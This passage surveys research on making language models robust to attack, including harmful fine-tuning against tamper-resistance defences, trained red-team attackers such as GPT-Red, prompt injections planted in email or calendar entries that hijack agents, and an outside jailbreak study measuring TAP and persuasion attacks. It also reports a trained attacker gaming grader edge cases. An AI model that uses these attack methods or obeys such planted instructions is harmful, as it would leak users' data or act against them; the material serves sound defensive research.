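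Calling a defence broken whenever harmfulness rises above its starting level sets a low bar, because a model could become slightly more harmful and still be much safer than an undefended one. But on Llama-3.1-8B, the defences had almost no lasting effect at the highest learning rate, and all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. VAA was an exception on Zephyr-7B, where it kept harmfulness low throughout. It trains against small worst-case changes to the weights and gives extra attention to the examples the model handles worst. In some other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability, which would make the model less useful to an attacker.

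### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

*TamperBench* searches for the best settings of each attack instead of fixing them in advance. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Six attacks fine-tuned the model for harmful purposes, two used harmless data, and one changed the model's internal representations without changing its weights. An automatic search tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, or 7,560 trials in all.

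The benchmark reports the most harmful result among attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% of its starting value. This cap excludes models that comply with everything but have become too incompetent to help. Without the cap, the search for the most harmful result lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the cap, every model's StrongREJECT score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts, was the most damaging method on 14 of the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as effective, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84 for jailbreak-tuning. Greater size didn't protect Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which reached 0.93 in a smaller search with one kind of attack,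 compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

TAR did better than the other four defended versions, but the improvement was small and the model was much less capable. TAR lowered the worst-case StrongREJECT score from 0.88 to about 0.76. Before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Formatting errors accounted for 0.08 of that loss, and wrong answers for the rest. Because StrongREJECT also gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers, some of TAR's apparent safety may come from being a worse model. StrongREJECT is also an imperfect test of TAR, because it measures refusal, whereas TAR's developers had concentrated on hazardous knowledge.

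*TamperBench* also applied seven defences to each of three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Booster and three others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet harmfulness after an attack still averaged at least 0.70.

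### Tuning a defence against a weak attack

Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so *TamperBench* tested weak and strong attacks separately. It limited the weak attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. A 40-trial search on each undefended model found the most damaging attack within those limits. *TamperBench* then searched for the defence settings that best resisted that attack. Finally, it searched again for the most damaging weak and full-strength attacks on each defended model, so the attacker could adapt to the new settings.

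They did this for Booster and for another research group's version of TAR. The table shows the improvements they highlight.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness under the weak attack | Harmfulness under the full attack, after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.07 | at least 0.82 |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 → 0.41 | at least 0.82 |
| TAR variant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 → 0.22 | at least 0.82 |

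Tuned Booster gives Qwen3-8B almost no lasting protection against the full attack, though a developer who tested it with only the weak attack would think the problem nearly solved. In five of the six combinations of defence and model, tuning did reduce how much the defence lowered the model's general ability.

The experiment strengthened the attack used to choose the defence's settings, but it didn't lengthen the attack inside training, where Booster still simulated a single step. The team also didn't tune the defences against the full attack, so the results don't show whether doing so would have produced a stronger defence or whether these methods can't resist full-strength fine-tuning at any setting.

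### Newer defences and who has tested them

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tests the more direct remedy of lengthening the inner attack. Its defence, PATCHER, makes this practical by reusing each attack. In the main experiments, PATCHER simulated 15 attacks of 300 steps and trained against each for 1,000 defence steps. That is 4,500 attack steps in total, compared with 48,000 for TAR, which simulated 750 attacks of 64 steps. But an attack becomes outdated if it is reused for too long. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 8.8% of the time when PATCHER had replaced its attack every 200 steps, compared with 18.2% when it had replaced it every 1,000.

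PATCHER's developers fine-tuned defended versions of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of harmful and harmless data. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded for each source of harmful data.

| Defence | BeaverTails (also the source for PATCHER's simulated attacks) | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
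| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER greatly reduced harmfulness when the attacker's data resembled the data in its simulated attacks, even though the real attack was much longer. Most of that advantage disappeared when the attacker used Toxic-DPO. Longer simulated attacks therefore narrowed the search gap but left a large attack-set gap. This would also explain why lengthening them beyond about 300 steps helped little. The developers similarly suggest that the simulated and real attacks diverge when their data differ. They also found that the defence weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

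The TAR figures are somewhat suspect because TAR did far worse than ordinary safety training in this test, whereas *TamperBench* found it slightly helpful or neutral. PATCHER's developers may not have found good settings for TAR on such a small model. A search in late 2026 found no published retest of PATCHER by an outside group, so its results appear to be as unchecked as TAR's were before Qi and colleagues examined them.

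SEAM, another recent defence, trains the model so that fine-tuning it for harmful purposes damages its general abilities. This training doesn't simulate an attacker's whole run. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, retested SEAM and TAR with attacks that need no fine-tuning, and reached success rates between 16% and 96%. A longer simulated fine-tuning run wouldn't necessarily have helped, because these attacks were outside the attack set.

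*Deep Ignorance* makes the largest recent claim, resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Its method is to filter the training data instead of training against an attacker. A small retest by Rosati and colleagues did not settle whether the claim holds.

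## Learned attackers, human red teams and deployed models

Most of the inner attackers so far have been short searches that start almost from scratch each time. The attacker can also be a person or a trained language model, both of which can reuse tricks that worked before. Companies now use such attackers to harden their products, and outside researchers have measured how well some of those products resist attack.

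### People with a search tool

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) hired contractors as attackers for *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their system added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and that sentence was not supposed to describe an injury to any character. A language model generated candidate sentences, and a classifier rejected those it labelled as injurious. The contractors tried to write injuries that the classifier would let through. No program could reliably recognise an injury, so people also had to check the results.

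Training had three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased their successful attacks to make about 12,500 more. In the last round, contractors produced 4,904 examples with a rewriting tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and ranked replacements by how much each would lower the classifier's injury score. This is close to GCG, except that a person chooses the swaps and makes sure the text still describes an injury.

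The table shows the average time contractors took to find one failure. Both classifiers trained on the same number of examples, so the difference comes from the kind of data.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training produced a modest gain, doubling the time an attacker needed to find a failure. In an hour, someone using the tool would find about two failures instead of four or five. Training produced no measurable gain on ordinary stories, where the first and last classifiers each missed two of 2,447 injuries.

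Even the doubling may overstate the method's benefit. The contractors' successes tended to be borderline cases, such as an injury that the text only implies, and the researchers found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves. The classifier may also have partly learned to recognise the contractors' style. The contractors attacked only a few versions of the classifier, whereas the inner loop of Mądry and colleagues attacks a new version at every training step. A contractor could therefore reuse one trick many times before retraining made it useless.

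Ziegler and colleagues also tried to replace the contractors with a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a high reward. They had no automatic way to judge whether text described an injury, so they rewarded the model for text on which two classifiers disagreed. The model often produced harmless sentences that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its output became repetitive.

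### How an attacker and a defender train each other

Later attackers have had better rewards and far more computation. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to write prompt injections. Each round of training works roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a defender model, a task for it (such as handling someone's email) and a goal for the attacker (such as sending a secret key to a website).
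2. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it, within a limited number of tries.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by altering something that a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the injection in place.
5. Both models update on their rewards.

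For prompt injections, the rewards amount to something like

$$r_{\text{attack}}=V\,S,\qquad r_{\text{defend}}=(1-S)\,C$$

where V is 1 if the attack obeys the rules, S is 1 if it achieves its goal, and C is 1 if the defender completes the user's task. All three are otherwise 0. If the defender ignores the injection but fails at the task, neither side earns anything, so this is a bilevel problem and not a min-max one. The factor C also stops the defender from winning by refusing to work.

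The attacker stores what it learns in its weights, so unlike GCG, it doesn't have to rediscover a good trick for every example. The training run was also far larger than is usual for inner attacks, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent production models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, the same repetitiveness that Ziegler and colleagues saw. The reward encourages this, because an attacker with one reliable trick gains nothing by finding a second. The defender then trains on variations of that trick and, like the *Sleeper Agents* models, may stay vulnerable to other attacks. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model didn't always work on the others, so the attacker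 had learned to adapt to its target.

A trained attacker will also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one exercise, the defender was told never to output Unicode symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use such edge cases. As with cross-entropy for image classifiers, the attacker's score can rise without the attack becoming more dangerous.

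Two experiments compare a learning attacker with a fixed one:

- Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, report that training both sides together improved safety by 17.33% over training the defender alone against a static attacker. They also tested their models with attacks from outside the game, including PAIR and AutoDAN.
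- Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three attackers: a fixed language model, the same kind of model with the ability to try out its attacks, and one that learned during training. The learning attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest.

The second experiment is close to a clean test of whether a stronger inner attack produces a different model. However, OpenAI's benchmarks for this type of attack favour the learning attacker, because GPT-Red generated five of the six. The sixth, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people attack each other's prompts.

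*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) adapts GRPO, a training algorithm that scores each attempt relative to others on the same task, and introduces the training in stages.

### What developers report about their products

Google and OpenAI have both described adversarial training for products that people use.

| Product | Attack used in training | Held-out test | Success rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
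| Gemini 2.5 (May 2025) | Injections from three search methods, plus thousands of rewrites | The same searches, aimed at a calendar tool left out of training | 94.6% for the best search |
| Atlas browser agent (December 2025) | A language model trained by reinforcement learning | None published | None published |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | Injections written by GPT-Red | GPT-Red, in scenarios from a public competition | Below 4% |

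The two percentages aren't comparable. Google's is the share of conversations in which the single best injection worked, while OpenAI's is an average over many attempts, in different scenarios.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detail. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry to make Gemini send out private data, such as a passport number. Two of the search methods, TAP and Actor-Critic, use language models to refine an injection written in plain language. Beam Search adds random tokens to a simple injection and keeps the ones that help. Google generated thousands of variations of the successful injections, then trained Gemini to ignore them and do what the user had asked.

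The table shows success rates before training (Gemini 2.0) and after (Gemini 2.5). The searches ran afresh against each model.

| Search method | Email tool, included in training | Calendar tool, left out |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Google summarises this as an average reduction of about 47%, which matches the average drop in percentage points. Beam Search accounts for 60% of that drop. As with refusal training, the model learned to resist strange token strings much better than persuasive language. TAP needed only 2,160 queries to find an injection that worked in nearly every calendar conversation. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more vulnerable to plain-language attacks. In their experience, models that follow instructions better can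 be easier to attack.

Google first ran an easier test, using a collection of injections written for Gemini 2.0 and tools that weren't in the training data. The injections' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, and Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped there. They also point out that their harder test used the same three search methods as training, so nobody knows how well the training protects against other kinds of attack.

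OpenAI's browser agent reads web pages and can click, type and send email on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that tests each draft attack in a simulator, where it can see the agent's full reasoning and actions. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the reasoning. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all users, but didn't publish success rates from before or after the training.

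The later paper on GPT-Red does give figures. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI kept the stronger half for testing, along with several datasets and all agentic coding tasks. On these held-out tests, the model succeeded in just over 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. This is a good result for attacks chosen for their strength, but the model still failed in many cases.

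The success rate below 4% comes from letting GPT-Red attack the finished model in scenarios from a 2025 competition. This rate is an average over attempts, so a persistent attacker could do better. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about a third of the time. The test ran without OpenAI's other safeguards, so attacking the actual product should be harder.

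GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the same competition, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But those attacks were fixed in advance, like the collection that made the results of Google's first test misleading. There is no result for GPT-5.6 against a strong attacker, human or machine, that adapts to it and had no part in its training.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker, though. In the competition's scenarios, with GPT-5.1 as the target, it found working attacks more often than the human contestants had. OpenAI also tested it on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in the company's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the agent to reprice an expensive item at $0.50.

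Its training covers some attacks much better than others. Wallace and colleagues say it was trained less on images, conversations over several turns, and jailbreaks that ask for forbidden content.

### An outside test of three Anthropic models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the largest outside test here, used an uncensored open model to try to jailbreak three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

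Two of the attack families, TAP and PAP, ran in full on all three models. TAP was limited to three steps. PAP rewrites a request only once, without feedback, using a persuasion technique such as an appeal to authority. Their combined success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
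| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAP, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working, even over about 47,000 attempts per model, but attacks that adapt to the target still work. They also work quickly, with more than half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models coming at the first step.

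The rows for answered attempts exclude empty replies, which Fable 5 returned 44% of the time and Opus 4.8 returned 9% of the time. Without them, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against TAP nearly disappears, but its advantage against persuasion remains. Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to answer. A separate filter in front of the model could also produce empty replies, and a tester who sees only the output can't tell which happened.

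The apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is also uncertain. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker model, which may have been stronger. A stronger attacker probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because it wouldn't cause Fable 5.1 to do better than Fable 5 on requests involving child safety, as it did. Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, since Opus 4.8 comes out worse if one or two judges are enough to confirm a success.

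The models also failed on different subjects. Attacks requesting phishing or ransomware succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8 and at or near 0% on both Fable models. Attacks involving psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1. Differences this large between subjects could come from a coverage gap or from different policies about what to refuse.

### Counting the attacker's computation

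A success rate doesn't measure how much effort an attack took. Ziegler and colleagues measured that effort in minutes, and Ehghaghi and colleagues measure it in arithmetic operations. Running a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and computing a gradient takes about another 4NL. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations used by the target, any attacker model and the judge, then plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of operations used. A convenient summary is the number of operations needed to succeed on half the requests.

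The table lists the compute used by attacks of up to ten steps, in trillions of operations. The template attack picks at random from eight ready-made jailbreaks.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| The same, with safety reinforcement learning | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

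The larger Qwen2.5 model looks 20 times harder to break with GCG, but it also has about 15 times as many weights, so each step takes about 15 times as much compute. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model. An attacker can avoid some of that compute by preparing the attack on a small model. GCG strings made for the 0.5-billion-weight model worked on 15% of requests to an 8-billion-weight model.

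The last two rows are more relevant to learned attackers, because the safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language. After this training, PAIR needed more resources, and its success rate after ten steps fell from 98% to 75%. But GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to GCG's strings lying outside the training data. That would explain why the training didn't protect against GCG, but not why it made the model easier to break. Ten steps is a very short GCG attack, so "not reached" doesn't mean the original model would resist a full one.

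All the models in this study are open and have at most 8 billion weights. An outsider can't do the same calculation for a closed product because they don't know N, but they could count queries or dollars as a rough substitute. Shi and colleagues, for example, put the cost of a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10.

### Why these results can't isolate the training attack

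A product's success rate can change for reasons other than the inner attack. Google's experiments show how much another safeguard can contribute. One of Google's simplest defences is a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. The table shows TAP's success rate on the calendar tool.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no adversarial training | 100% | 10.8% |
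| Gemini 2.5, adversarial training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

Anyone who saw only the starting and final figures, 100% and 6.2%, might credit the training. In fact, the warning did nearly all the work, and training reduced the rate by about five points with or without it. (Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be less effective in more complicated attacks.)

Real products combine several such layers. OpenAI says it also uses automated monitoring to detect and block injections, and its December 2025 update to Atlas both introduced the retrained model and strengthened the surrounding safeguards.

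The models change too. Gemini 2.5 was adversarially trained, but it was also more capable than Gemini 2.0. On one set of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, but those models differ in much more than GPT-Red's contribution. OpenAI had also been using earlier versions of its trained attacker since GPT-5.2, so none of its recent models was trained without one.

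Outside testers know even less. Franco could see only the text that Anthropic's models returned. The higher rate for Fable 5.1 could come from a weaker attack in training, an effort to make the model answer more questions, or the newer attacker model used in the test. Testing every model with the same attacker would rule out the last explanation but couldn't separate the first two.

A developer such as OpenAI could separate them by training two copies of a production model that differ only in whether GPT-Red or an ordinary model like GPT-5.5 wrote the injections used in training. An independent team would then attack both copies with the other safeguards turned off. OpenAI's experiment on the smaller model was similar, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and mostly used GPT-Red's attacks.
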